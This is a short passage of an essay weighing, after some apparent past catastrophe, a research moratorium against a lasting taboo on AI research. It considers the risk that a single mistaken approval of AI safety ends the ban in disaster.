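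In the example, waiting is worthwhile mainly because research makes AI safer. Banning all the relevant research would give up that benefit, but allowing safety research would preserve some of the skills people needed to break the ban. This favours a moratorium if survivors think AI could one day be safe. But under a moratorium, somebody has to consider every claim that its condition has been met, and over many centuries a single mistaken approval could end it in disaster. People who kept a taboo would refuse to consider any such claim, even a correct one.
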